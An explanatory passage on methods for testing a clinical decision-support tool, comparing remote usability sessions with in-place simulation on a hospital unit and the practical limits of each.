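Twenty hours of clinicians' time is not much for testing a tool that will advise on thousands of patients. But the result holds only for the wrong recommendation the team chose, so a second case with a subtler error would be more informative than another twenty people rejecting an absurd one. Remote usability sessions, like other usability sessions, can't show whether anyone would open an optional tool on a busy day or what a nurse would say on seeing the dose.

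In-place simulation puts a mannequin or an actor in an empty bay of the real unit, with the hospital's own monitors, staff and software settings. The hospital saves the cost of a simulation suite, and clinicians don't have to travel. The main advantage is that it tests the local configuration, including whether the alert reaches the right phone, whether the dose appears in the unit of measurement that the pumps use, and whether the nurse can see the screen from the bedside. A vendor's laboratory can't find faults of this kind. In-place simulation does less to make behaviour realistic, since the doctors still know they are being tested.

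Testing on the unit also has practical drawbacks. The team needs a free bed space and staff who can leave their patients, so it will tend to cancel when the unit is full. The remaining sessions take place on quiet days and don't show how clinicians respond to the tool on crowded ones. The team must also keep the invented patient out of the live record, or someone might act on a fictional order. A separate test copy of the software solves this, but it may lack the latest settings, which were the reason for testing on the unit.
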